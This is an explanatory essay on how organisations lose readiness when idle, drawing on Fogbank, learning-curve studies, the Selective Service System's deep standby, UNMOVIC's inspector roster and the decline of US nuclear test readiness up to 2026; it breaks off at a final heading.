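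Some of the people who leave also take years to replace. The US Department of Energy's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up former nuclear weapons sites, shrank from 1,272 staff to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, a net loss of about 18 percent a year. *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds* (Barber, 2026) reports that of the 409 people who left in fiscal 2025, 312 did so under a government-wide resignation scheme and 180 held jobs critical to the office's mission. At the Hanford site in Washington state, project directors can take up to ten years to qualify for certain projects, and officials there said a colleague with two to five years on the job could still count as a new hire. The office has plenty of work, so idleness did not cause its losses, but its experience shows how long the staffing step in a readiness calculation can take.

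In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) used data on ambulance companies and their crews to separate the effects of turnover and skill decay. Both reduced performance, and turnover had about twice the effect. But ambulance crews work constantly, so their skills have little time to fade. In an agency with no work, skill decay would probably account for more of the loss.

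Stark (2020), in *Institutional Amnesia and Humanitarian Disaster Management*, also names staff turnover as the biggest cause of lost institutional memory, and describes how it leads agencies over time to drop procedures they wrote after a disaster. The people who remember why a procedure was written leave, and their successors see an expensive routine that nobody uses and abandon it. Crisis procedures are especially vulnerable because they have so little to do with an agency's daily business. The paper reviews other people's research and does not measure how often this happens, but it does suggest the simple precaution of recording the reason for a procedure along with the procedure.

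### Fogbank and the limits of written records

Good records only partly solve this problem because they do not fully capture tacit knowledge. This is the know-how that people hold through practice, such as the feel of a machine that is about to jam.

The best-known example in government is Fogbank, a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989 and then stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead that contained Fogbank, and found that it no longer knew how to make the material. The original production facility was gone, and GAO reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with experience of it had retired or left.

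The agency built a new facility and tried to reconstruct the method. The first results failed to meet the standard, and the engineers could not see why, since they appeared to be following the old process. According to a 2009 account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that was essential to the final product, and modern cleaning methods removed it. The engineers solved the problem by controlling the amount of the impurity, but by then the difficulties with Fogbank had cost an extra $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

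This story is partly a lesson about retiring experts, because experienced staff might have recognised a bad batch sooner. But the original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so neither a better manual nor thorough exit interviews would have recorded it. The know-how existed only in the combination of a particular plant, its suppliers and its working practices, and it was lost when production stopped. An organisation can reliably keep such know-how only by continuing to do the work, at least on a small scale.

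NNSA's staffing is still short of what it says it needs. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) found that the agency's planned budget requests through fiscal year 2026 would fund about 200 fewer positions than its own 2020 study had called for.

### Measuring what an organisation loses

Economists have tried to measure the combined effect of forgetting, departures and disrupted teamwork by watching what happens to a factory's productivity when its output falls. The standard model treats experience as a stock that leaks:

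K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here K(t) is the organisation's accumulated experience this month, q(t − 1) is what it produced last month, and λ (lambda) is the fraction of experience it retains from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the organisation's experience equals everything it has ever made. If λ is less than 1, older experience counts for less than recent experience, and an organisation that stops producing moves back along its learning curve.

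*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) applied this model to the Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, but its output varied from 4 to 42 a year, which makes forgetting easier to detect. The first 112 aircraft followed the usual learning curve, with the labour needed for each falling to about a sixth of what the first had taken. Then orders slumped and the hours per aircraft began to rise. They were still rising when production picked up again, and peaked in March 1980. A model without forgetting fits only the first half of this history.

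Benkard's estimate of λ was 0.96. A loss of 4 percent a month sounds small, but it compounds:

0.96^12 = 0.61

Lockheed therefore lost about 39 percent of its experience over a year. Staff departures of 10 percent a year would explain only about a fifth of that rate of loss. Benkard points to an unusual feature of the company's union contract, which let senior workers claim better jobs as they opened and displace junior workers during layoffs. Filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. An agency that reorganises often may lose experience in the same way, even if no staff leave.

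At this rate, with λ at 0.96, an inspectorate that had carried out ten inspections a month for many years would have a stock of experience of 10 / (1 − 0.96), or 250. After a year with no inspections, the stock would fall to 153. Benkard found that doubling experience cut the labour needed to build an aircraft by 35 to 40 percent. If inspections worked the same way, each one would then take 36 to 43 percent more hours than before the idle year. After another year at ten a month, the stock would have recovered only to 191, still almost a quarter below where it started.

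The size of λ is in dispute. The first well-known estimates came from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built to a standard design in the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that the yards forgot extremely fast. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. Thompson's rates of forgetting were much lower and "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by the blogger kingcnut, cites figures from the physicist César Hidalgo that put the original estimate at 15 to 25 percent a month and Thompson's at 3 to 6 percent.

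| Estimate | Kept each month | Kept after one year | Kept after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote, Beckman and Epple | 75–85% | 3–14% | Almost nothing |
| Liberty ships, Thompson, as kingcnut reports it | 94–97% | 48–69% | 2–16% |
| Lockheed L-1011, Benkard | 96% | 61% | 9% |

The Lockheed result has critics too. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argued that earlier researchers had mistaken other problems for forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's rival, and had detailed cost data for its MD-80. Clement (2011) explains in *Is forgetting a problem?* that they added parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts to the model, and found that these accounted for most of the rise in costs at McDonnell Douglas. They had no data on parts shortages at Lockheed and used a substitute, but the estimated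 effect of forgetting shrank there as well.

They also looked at strikes, when the workforce stopped practising while supervisors and managers kept the line going. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal. Benkard had also tested whether a 1977 strike explained Lockheed's trouble and found that it did not.

The strikes are the most useful evidence here for planning standby capacity. They suggest that an organisation can survive a pause with little harm if the same workers return and the people who understand the whole process never leave. This is a better guide than any single value of λ, because none of these factories shut down for years, and applying their monthly rates to a decade of idleness goes far beyond the data. The five-year column in the table shows how much the result depends on the choice of rate, and is not a forecast.

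Two agencies that went without work for years provide more direct evidence. Both kept a small headquarters, but one, an American agency, let its national network go, while the other, a United Nations inspectorate, kept a list of trained people it could call.

### The draft agency in deep standby

The Selective Service System is the US agency that would draft people into the armed forces in a major war. In 1973, when the last draft ended, it had about 5,200 staff and a budget of $83.5 million. According to the Congressional Research Service (1984), Congress had already passed amendments in 1971 that required an "active standby organization" with enough people to resume full operations immediately.

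The money for this did not last. President Ford ended the registration of young men in 1975, and the Selective Service System closed its state and local offices in 1976, entering what it called "deep standby". In a GAO report, *What Are the Capabilities of the Selective Service System?*, Staats (1978) found that the agency had about 100 paid staff and a budget of $6.3 million. It had lost 98 percent of its employees in five years, along with the volunteer local boards that decide which men can defer or avoid service.

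A headquarters, the law and about 715 part-time National Guard and reserve officers remained. The officers trained in draft procedures at monthly weekend drills and for two weeks each year, and were to reopen the system in an emergency. They studied registration, classification and the other steps separately, and nobody had ever tested them on the whole process. Many had not visited the offices where they would work, and told the auditors they did not know whether those offices would have telephones, clerks or forms. A year later, an agency official acknowledged to GAO that the agency had still not settled its agreements with the states or identified its registration sites.

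While the agency was in deep standby, though, its estimated readiness time improved. In 1977 it expected to deliver the first draftee 110 days after mobilisation and 100,000 draftees after 150. It then gave men 10 days to report instead of 30, and told its reserve officers to turn up within 3 days instead of 30. Those and other changes cut the estimates to 85 and 125 days. But in October 1977 the Defense Department decided it needed the first draftees in 30 days and 100,000 in 60. The agency said it could meet the new deadlines with a budget of $9.5 million, but Congress gave it $7 million.

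The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Carter brought back draft registration the following summer. In two weeks in July, 87 percent of men born in 1960 and 1961 registered. But the agency had had six months of publicity in which to prepare, and no draft was expected. Its main difficulty was finding, appointing and training more than 10,000 volunteers for the draft boards. Its spending rose from $9 million in 1980 to $27 million in 1981, according to OpenTheBooks' *Selective Service System*.

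The agency rebuilt its list of names within months, but its trained network took much longer to rebuild. The revival never tested whether the agency could do its main job, because Congress did not restore its power to draft anyone.

GAO's *Selective Service* (1997) later compared the cost of keeping the agency as it was with two cheaper options. One would suspend registration but keep the boards. The other would return the agency to deep standby.

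| | Current operations | Registration suspended | Deep standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 197 | 123 | 77 |
| Part-time reservists | 745 authorised, 518 funded | 504 | 305 |
| Volunteer board members | 10,635 | 10,635 | None |
| Annual cost | $22.9 million | $17.2 million | $11.6 million |
| Days to first draftees | 193 | 217 | 374 |
| Cost of restoring full operations | None | $17.2 million | $22.8 million |

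Moving from deep standby to the middle option costs $5.6 million a year and saves 157 days, or about $36,000 a year for each day saved. Keeping registration going too costs another $5.7 million a year and saves only 24 more days, or about $238,000 a year for each. The boards were much better value than registration. Board members were unpaid, so the agency paid mainly for the staff and training behind them, and the boards had taken the longest to rebuild in 1980.

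Deep standby would save $8.5 million in the first year, after severance costs, and $11.3 million in each later year. The savings would cover the cost of a later revival in a little over two years. A government that expects decades of peace could therefore expect to save far more than a revival would cost, provided it could accept waiting an extra six months for its first draftees.

These figures deserve some suspicion because they came from the agency itself, which had an interest in showing that cuts were dangerous. GAO judged whether they were reasonable but did not validate them. The 193 days was the Pentagon's deadline at the time, so the agency may have been able to move faster. Until 1994 the deadline had been 13 days. In 1978 the agency said it could deliver its first draftee from deep standby in 85 days, but in 1997 it said this would take 374 days.

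Some of that difference reflects experience. Officials told GAO that they had added time to their estimates after the 1980 revival, and that they doubted men would register as willingly in a war as they had in peacetime. The 1978 estimate was probably too optimistic, and the 1997 one may have been too cautious. Nobody can say by how much, because the agency has not drafted anyone since 1973. The estimated readiness time more than quadrupled without any test in between, so it is a weak basis for a war plan.

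The question came up again in 2012, when GAO estimated the cost of a version of deep standby that would keep registration. It would have cut the annual budget from $24.4 million to $17.8 million, according to Nextgov's *Is the military draft system on the chopping block?* (2012), and GAO estimated first-year savings of $4.8 million. Judging by the 1997 estimates, registration is the part of the system that is quickest to rebuild.

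### The inspectors who waited for Iraq

Weapons inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them back. UNSCOM had spent seven years finding and destroying Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments had lent it many of its experts and still paid their salaries. With no inspections to carry out, most of those experts went back to their old jobs.

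A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Swedish diplomat Hans Blix took charge in March 2000 and had to build a team of inspectors for a country that would not let them in.

Blix's answer was a small permanent staff and a large roster. The core staff in New York, about 60 professionals by 2002, held UN contracts, so their own governments could not simply recall them. They also had real work to do, organising UNSCOM's archive, studying satellite photographs of Iraqi sites and checking Iraq's import contracts for goods with military uses. The people on the roster kept their ordinary jobs in laboratories, ministries and companies. They took a training course of several weeks and agreed to come when UNMOVIC called. The first course ran in the summer of 2000, and by the autumn of 2002 UNMOVIC had trained more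 than 200 people.

The arrangement was tested on 8 November 2002, when the Security Council demanded that Iraq readmit the inspectors and gave them 45 days to resume work. They carried out their first inspections 19 days later, on 27 November. By late January UNMOVIC had about 260 people in Iraq, of whom about 100 were inspectors. By the time they withdrew in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, they had made 731 inspections at 411 sites.

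This is a far better result than anything the Selective Service System could claim, but UNMOVIC had some advantages. It needed hundreds of people, while the draft needed thousands. The threat of war had been growing for most of 2002, so the call was not a surprise. The idle period between UNMOVIC's first training course and its first inspection was a little over two years. Many of its experts also used their technical skills every day in their regular jobs, and a roster of such people decays much more slowly than a list of people who took one course and never practiced what they learned.

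After the invasion, the United States sent its own teams to search for weapons, which left UNMOVIC with no access to Iraq and no prospect of any. The Security Council did not close it, but its core staff shrank as contracts ended. Those who stayed kept running training courses, updating the roster and studying satellite images. In June 2007 the Washington Post reported that about 20 experts were still at work in New York, that the roster held about 300 people from 50 countries, and that the operation cost more than $10 million a year. That is roughly $33,000 a year for each person on the roster, including the cost of the core staff and offices.

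UNMOVIC survived this long partly because it drew on a fund of Iraqi oil money and did not have to ask governments for a new contribution every year. The experts who stayed had UN salaries, an archive that few others could use, and a mandate that nobody had formally withdrawn, but they had no inspections to do. People who joined the roster after 2003 learned from inspectors who had worked in Iraq but never got the chance to inspect there themselves, and each year fewer of the experienced inspectors remained.

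The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate on 29 June 2007. Before UNMOVIC closed, its staff wrote a history of Iraq's weapons programmes of more than a thousand pages, and the UN put the archive into storage under tight restrictions. While packing up the New York office that August, staff found containers that the organisation had lost track of. Inspectors had brought them back from Iraq in 1996, and an inventory listed them as holding phosgene, a chemical weapon.

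The documents survived, but the roster lapsed because no one now had the job of calling its members, training them or finding replacements. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency both had permanent inspectors with regular work, but no such body existed for biological weapons or missiles, so the UN lost its only standing team of inspectors in those fields. When the UN needed investigators for chemical attacks in Syria in 2013, it borrowed most of them from the chemical weapons organisation and the World Health Organization. It chose Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had been an inspector in Iraq in the 1990s, to lead them.

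## The decline of US readiness to test nuclear weapons

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992, underground in Nevada. By then it had carried out 1,054 tests in 47 years, or about 22 a year, and 928 of them were in Nevada. It has observed a moratorium since, but the government still requires the Department of Energy to be able to test again within a set time.

The draft agency and the Iraq inspectorate mainly had to find and train people. An underground nuclear test also requires rare equipment, a safe site and approval under strict safety laws, and all of these have had more than thirty years to decay.

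### What an underground test takes

*Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) describes how a test works, drawing on interviews with retired testers at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. A crew drills a shaft hundreds or thousands of feet deep, in rock with no faults through which gas could escape. A crane lowers a rack that holds the bomb and its instruments, and cables connect the rack to recording equipment on the surface. The cables are built to block gas, because radioactive gas could otherwise travel up inside them. Before firing, the crew fills the shaft with layers of sand and gravel and seals it with plugs of grout or epoxy, a process called stemming. When the bomb detonates, the instruments have only microseconds to send their readings before the explosion destroys them.

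Keeping the debris underground takes judgement as well as engineering. In 1970 a test called Baneberry leaked a large radioactive cloud, and some of the fallout drifted as far as Vermont. Faults near the shaft contributed, as did the bomb's modest size, because small explosions can be harder to contain than large ones.

The time needed to prepare a nuclear test depends on which kind of test the government wants. A B-2 bomber could drop a bomb over the open ocean as a show of force, with no shaft and hardly any instruments, though this would break the 1963 treaty that bans tests in the atmosphere. Firing a weapon from the stockpile in an existing shaft takes more work, especially if scientists want detailed data. A new design might need its own shaft and a full set of instruments.

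### Why the government kept the option

The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing in late 1958. In September 1961 the Soviets suddenly resumed and, by Steeves's count, carried out 57 tests before the end of the year, including the largest explosion in history. Robert Osborne, a Los Alamos engineer, recalled that within six months of the moratorium the staff had dispersed so far that they could no longer perform a comprehensive test.

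The United States fired a small underground test in Nevada two weeks after the Soviets resumed testing. But it did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962, so its readiness time was two weeks or nearly eight months, depending on the type of test.

When President Kennedy negotiated the 1963 treaty, the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that it would make the country complacent, so they made their support conditional on a set of "safeguards". These safeguards, which were revised for later treaties, commit the government to keeping its weapons laboratories staffed, monitoring other countries' nuclear programmes and staying able to resume the tests that a treaty prohibits.

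In November 1993, President Clinton issued a directive, known as PDD-15, requiring the Energy Department to stay capable of conducting a nuclear test within two to three years of an order. Congress wanted a shorter deadline, and in 2003 the Senate voted 98 to 1 for a defence bill that set a goal of 18 months. But by 2009 the department's auditors were again using three years as the standard.

The Biden administration restated the target in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the policy now calls for a test within 36 months, using a weapon from the existing stockpile and "limited diagnostics". It assumes that the government will overcome the obstacles in current laws and regulations. The deadline matches the outer limit set in 1993, but it now applies to an easier test and excludes the time needed to overcome those obstacles, which may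 be the longest delay.

### What the auditors found

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Test Readiness Program* (2002) concluded that Nevada's ability to meet the three-year deadline for conducting a nuclear test was at risk. Its *Follow-up Audit of Test Readiness at the Nevada Test Site* (2009) found that this ability had deteriorated further.

| | 2002 audit | 2009 audit |
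|---|---|---|
| Key positions | 209 | 183 |
| Positions that existing staff could not fill | At least 36 | 34 |
| Time to complete the safety studies | Up to 28 months | Nearly four years |
| Annual spending on readiness | $10 million planned | $15.7 million on average |
| Annual spending needed, by official estimates | $15 million | $17.5 million |

The share of positions that nobody could fill rose only from 17 percent in 2002 to 19 percent in 2009, but the 2009 figure understates the shortage because it counts some people more than once. The contractor that ran the site had 122 qualified people for its 183 positions. It filled 149 of them by giving some people more than one job, which left 34 empty. If every position had needed its own person, 61 would have been empty, a third of the total. The real shortage was probably between 34 and 61, since one person can do two jobs that fall at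 different stages of a test. Thirty of the 122 qualified people had never taken part in a test.

The main losses had come earlier. Nevada lost nearly half of its test-experienced staff in the five years before the 2002 audit, or about 13 percent a year. Those who remained were almost 53 on average, and almost half could retire within five years. Managers had set up a "Retiree Corps" of former staff who were willing to help, but many members had no contact with the programme after leaving, and nobody had recorded what each was qualified to do. A mentoring scheme attracted too few people.

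Training did not make up for this. Many key staff had received no test-related training since the mid-1990s, and several who had been trained told the auditors that it was a poor substitute for a real test. By 2009 the site's training programmes consisted of lunchtime seminars and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a task without doing it.

In 2002 the warehouses held more than 30,000 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 600 pieces of heavy equipment and over 1,600 materials, but the auditors judged most of it obsolete and impossible to replace. Many of the shrink-wrapped oscilloscopes had not been switched on for testing since 1992. Manufacturers no longer made the oscilloscopes' cathode ray tubes or supported the computers that ran the tests, and programmers would have had to rewrite hundreds of pieces of software. NNSA, the agency in charge, later adapted some old cameras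 to modern computers, but ran short of money before it finished.

A computer model was meant to show whether the Nevada test site was still ready to conduct a nuclear test. But nobody had a full plan for a test under current conditions, so the model could only simulate one as crews had run it in 1992. It could not account for newer safety rules, which had ended practices such as working 48 hours without a break.

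NNSA disputed parts of the 2002 audit. It argued that much of the technical skill was in the weapons laboratories and that buying equipment before choosing a particular test would cost a lot and achieve little. The auditors accepted the second point. In 2009, the managers in Nevada were still confident they could meet the deadline by borrowing staff from other experiments. This was a reasonable answer to the staff shortage, but it did not shorten the safety studies, which would take nearly four years.

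The auditors blamed the decline on a lack of money. The shortfall was only $1.8 million a year, about a tenth of the estimated need, which seems too small to explain everything they found, although the estimate may have been too low. More money also would not have prevented the aging of experienced staff.

### What was left by 2020

At the peak of testing, about 4,000 people at Los Alamos and 7,000 in Nevada worked on the programme. Steeves reports that only a fraction of that number remained by 2020, and that the worst loss was in containment, the work of keeping radioactive gas underground. Wendee Brunish, who once led the Los Alamos containment group, warned in 2014 that this expertise would soon be "almost non-existent".

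Thirty-three drilled shafts were available, provided they were still open and stable. Lowering a bomb into one would have been harder. The large crane had gone for salvage, and the wire ropes and pipes that lower the rack needed strength tests. Old racks were of little use because engineers build each one for a particular test. The gas-blocked cables had spent almost thirty years in the desert heat, and no company still made replacements. All the retired testers Steeves interviewed raised this problem. Production of the special grout and epoxy would also have had to resume.

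The area around the site also changed. Greater Las Vegas grew from 700,000 people at the time of the last test to about 2.1 million by 2020, and it now has much taller buildings that an underground explosion could shake. Steeves thinks that anything beyond a very small test there is now highly unlikely. The government has tested elsewhere, including on Amchitka Island in Alaska, but the island's facilities have decayed and it is part of a wildlife refuge. Spending on maintenance could not have stopped Las Vegas from growing, so the site's problem is closer to obsolescence than to neglect.

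### How small weaknesses add up

NNSA divides the work of a test into at least fourteen functional areas, such as containment, security, arming and firing, diagnostics, and drilling afterwards to collect samples. A test needs all of them. If each area works with probability p, and the areas succeed or fail independently, the chance that all fourteen work is

P = p^14

The percentages below are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones.

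| Chance that each area works | Chance that all fourteen work |
|---|---|
| 99% | 87% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 80% | 4% |

If each area were 95 percent reliable, the chance of a successful test would be only about 49 percent, yet an inspector who checked each area separately might report that the site was in good shape. For a 90 percent chance overall, each area would need to be more than 99 percent reliable. Perfecting a single area would raise the overall chance only from 49 to 51 percent. Losing one altogether would reduce it to zero, which is why the loss of containment expertise matters so much.

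Failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because a wave of retirements or a budget cut affects many areas at once. When failures cluster, the chance that everything works is higher than the formula gives. If each area has a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them work could be anywhere from 30 percent, if no two areas ever failed together, to 95 percent, if they always failed together. Clustering would probably put the true figure above 49 percent, but a site in trouble would then have several problems to fix at once.

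Not every failure ruins a test. A bad cable causes a delay if the crew finds it a year ahead, but could ruin the whole experiment if they find it after filling the shaft. The areas also have to work together, which practising them one at a time does not test. Steeves compares this to the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, which combined units that had little experience training together.

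### Why estimates run from six months to ten years

Published estimates of how long a test would take differ by a factor of twenty. Most of them are answers to different questions.

| Estimate | Test | Treatment of safety and environmental law |
|---|---|---|
| 6–10 months, NNSA's plan for fiscal year 2018 | Simple test | Waivers and simplified procedures |
| 24–36 months, same plan | Stockpile weapon with full instruments | No waivers specified |
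| 36 months, 2022 policy | Stockpile weapon with limited instruments | Obstacles assumed overcome |
| Nearly 4 years, 2009 audit | Safety studies alone | Full compliance |
| 60 months, NNSA's plan for fiscal year 2018 | Test to develop a new capability | No waivers specified |
| 5–10 years, two former testers | Underground test | Not specified |

The type of test explains part of the range. A government that wanted only to show that it could still explode a bomb might take one from the stockpile, lower it into an old shaft and record very little. Scientists who needed to know why an ageing warhead was not working as expected would have to design instruments and build a rack to hold them.

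A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that environmental, health and safety rules affected the response time more than technical requirements or the need to restore equipment did. According to the 2002 audit, one way of completing the safety studies would have taken 28 months and $19.2 million, leaving eight months of a 36-month deadline for any work that had to wait for the results. By 2009 the estimated time for the studies exceeded the deadline, so buying equipment faster could not have helped meet it.

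NNSA points out that the president could declare a national emergency and waive the restrictions. A waiver would keep paperwork from delaying a test, but it would not remove the danger of a leak, and most of the containment experts best able to judge that danger have retired. The two former testers who gave Steeves's longest estimate thought the risk of a radioactive release could still be significant after five to ten years, unless the country rebuilt much of its equipment and expertise.

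None of these estimates comes from a trial. Steeves notes that the nuclear weapons complex had made no formal attempt to improve on the testers' figure, which is the opinion of two well-informed people. Six to ten months looks optimistic for any underground test. A contractor could presumably supply a crane in that time, but unless enough of the old gas-blocked cables still work, the country would also need new ones, which nobody makes. Thirty-six months is more believable if the president grants waivers and asks for little data. A fully instrumented test that complied with every rule would probably take longer.

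### Partial practice, from a shared budget

NNSA has some ways to keep testers in practice without a nuclear explosion. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives but choose an amount and shape that cannot start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 of these experiments between the start of the moratorium and May 2024, about one a year, and NNSA plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

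These experiments take place in underground tunnels in Nevada. They exercise many of the skills a nuclear test would need, including diagnostics, and let younger scientists learn from the last people who have conducted one. But there is no nuclear blast to contain, so they provide little practice in choosing the rock, lowering a full-sized rack down a deep shaft or stemming it. NNSA also sets off chemical explosions underground for other research, which gives practice in some of these skills. The new equipment for subcritical experiments depends on construction funding, and Representative Susie Lee of Nevada warned in April 2026 that unstable funding could delay it, according to the Exchange Monitor's *EnergySec stresses importance of NNSS and non-explosive tests* (2026).

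Since fiscal year 2010, such work has been the only regular support for test readiness. NNSA stopped funding readiness as a separate programme that year, a decision the House Appropriations Committee commended. It now supports readiness through larger programmes, chiefly the one for stockpile research, technology and engineering, for which it requested $4.2 billion in fiscal year 2026. The old readiness programme's budget would have been less than 0.5 percent of that request.

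The change favoured skills and equipment that other experiments also use. Fast cameras and plutonium specialists are useful to the research programme whether or not the country ever tests again. A stemming plant is useful only if testing resumes, yet its funding competes with that of projects that produce results every year. The Nevada plant was already in decline, having been mothballed since 1992, but the budget change removed the one programme with a reason to restore it.

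The decline has become harder to measure because readiness spending no longer has its own budget line. In 2009 auditors could compare the $15.7 million that NNSA spent on readiness with the $17.5 million it said it needed. No one can make that comparison now, because the agency could attribute much of its research budget to readiness or almost none of it.

### Whether the decline was a mistake

The United States used to test nuclear weapons mainly to learn how they worked and whether they would still work. It now learns this through a programme called stockpile stewardship. Technicians take weapons apart to look for ageing, scientists carry out subcritical experiments and X-ray imitation bombs as they implode, and supercomputers combine the results with data from past tests. By 2020 the directors of the weapons laboratories had completed 24 annual assessments without reporting a need to test.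 GAO notes that the moratorium rests on the judgement that testing is unnecessary.

Joseph Martz, a senior scientist at Los Alamos, told Steeves that the ban had improved the science. He called testing "the world's biggest shortcut", because a designer who could blow up a weapon did not have to understand every detail of it. On this view, letting test readiness decline was sensible because it saved money on a method that the laboratories had replaced. The House committee also said in 2009 that diplomatic concerns and opposition in Nevada ruled out a test anyway.

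But test readiness exists for the occasion when stewardship fails. According to the 2002 audit, the government's stewardship plan lists a return to testing as an option if scientists find a new kind of fault or accumulate too many doubts. Scientists faced a similar problem during the first moratorium. They had found that four types of weapon already in service might produce a nuclear explosion if their chemical explosive went off at a single point, as it might if a bullet hit it. Calculations and non-nuclear experiments could not settle the matter, so Los Alamos carried out a series of extremely small nuclear tests and answered the most urgent questions within four months. Today's far better computers and X-ray machines might settle the same question. But the warheads are now much older than their designers intended, and each refurbishment makes them less like the versions that were tested.

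Even so, a technical fault seems unlikely to require a test within three years, because the country has several types of warhead and a problem with one would not disarm it. A president who wanted to answer a foreign test would care more about speed. But Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists agree a full American test would lead other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, makes the same argument about Russia and China, which have carried out far fewer tests and have weaker computing tools. If these specialists are right, the United States would gain little from being able to test quickly.

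It was therefore reasonable to let much of the equipment go, particularly equipment that engineers would have to redesign for any actual test. The case for keeping containment expertise was stronger, because much of it is tacit knowledge that records would not fully preserve, as with Fogbank. A small group of specialists with regular work would have cost little to keep and taken a long time to replace.

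The government also kept promising that it could conduct a test within 24 to 36 months while declining to pay for what its own officials said this required. It kept the deadline and, in 2022, made the test easier, when it could have announced that a test would take five years and that it accepted the delay.

### From the president's order to September 2026

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that the military would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin immediately. Soon afterwards he said in a television interview that the United States would test "like other countries do". Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the Nevada site, then said that the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. In mid-December the Congressional Research Service still could not tell what change of policy,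 if any, would follow.

US law already allowed a return to testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original law of 1992 lifts the ban on American tests if a foreign state tests. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so since the ban took effect in 1996. The Washington Times (2025) reported the same exception as part of a new defence bill. It also reported that the armed services committees had asked NNSA how much a full-scale test would cost and how long it would take to prepare. Congress had been setting and debating deadlines for two decades, but still lacked a current answer to either question.

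*NNSA's Williams* (Salem, 2026) reported that in January 2026 NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, left the decision about testing to the president. On 11 February Williams's deputy for defence programmes, David Beck, sent staff a memo of objectives to achieve by the end of 2028. Los Alamos Study Group (2026), a campaign group that obtained and published the memo, says the memo required detailed plans for each objective by 7 March. One objective was to carry out the president's directive on testing, but *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) reported that the memo listed the next steps on testing as "TBD".

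The budget also showed no sign of a crash programme. NNSA requested a record $27.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2027, 35 percent more than the year before, but none of it was specifically for testing, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026). Skilled staff were also in short supply. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2026), Senator Jack Reed complained that the administration had dismissed hundreds of NNSA's roughly 2,000 trained nuclear personnel in 2025. He said he had met one whom the agency urgently called back a week later.

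On 13 May 2026, the day of that hearing, Wright said the country did not need to resume explosive testing, though he and Williams both acknowledged that the president could choose to, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Wright* (2026).

Congress has mostly continued to ask questions about test readiness. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* reports that some Republican offices in the Senate had considered proposing measures to improve readiness for extremely small nuclear tests, but the Senate Armed Services Committee took up no amendments on testing. In June, its members directed NNSA to brief them on nuclear explosive test readiness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

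A proposal from the other side of the debate would lengthen the fastest timetable. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, from Nevada congressman Horsford, would require the president to notify Congress at least 180 days before a test. The notice period would not delay a three-year project if it ran alongside the other work, but it could take up most of the six to ten months needed for a simple test.

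NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026. NNSA (2026) describes it as a chemical explosion that involved no nuclear material and will help the United States detect small nuclear tests by other countries.

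## Why money for unused capacity shrinks and the decay goes unnoticed

In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 percent of voters put hurricane protection first. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but the wording is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

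*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) cites these polls and describes a similar loss of interest after earlier storms. Hurricane Betsy led the federal government to expand its levee work in New Orleans in 1965. The work was due to finish in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then 2008, so it was unfinished when Katrina arrived in 2005. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, President Clinton reorganised the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), but preparedness lapsed during the years without a major storm. After Katrina, Congress reorganised FEMA again and provided $3.6 billion for flood control.

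A crisis brings money because everyone can see what was missing. In quiet years, standby capacity competes for money with schools and hospitals, whose users notice a cut at once, while hardly anyone notices a cut to something nobody is using. Even when readiness works, voters cannot see the benefit because it is harm that does not happen.

Quiet years also make the capacity look unnecessary, though they are weak evidence that it is. If the chance of needing it is 2 percent a year, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. Officials reviewing its budget after a decade would probably find ten years of spending and no use, even if the capacity was well worth having.

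### What voters reward

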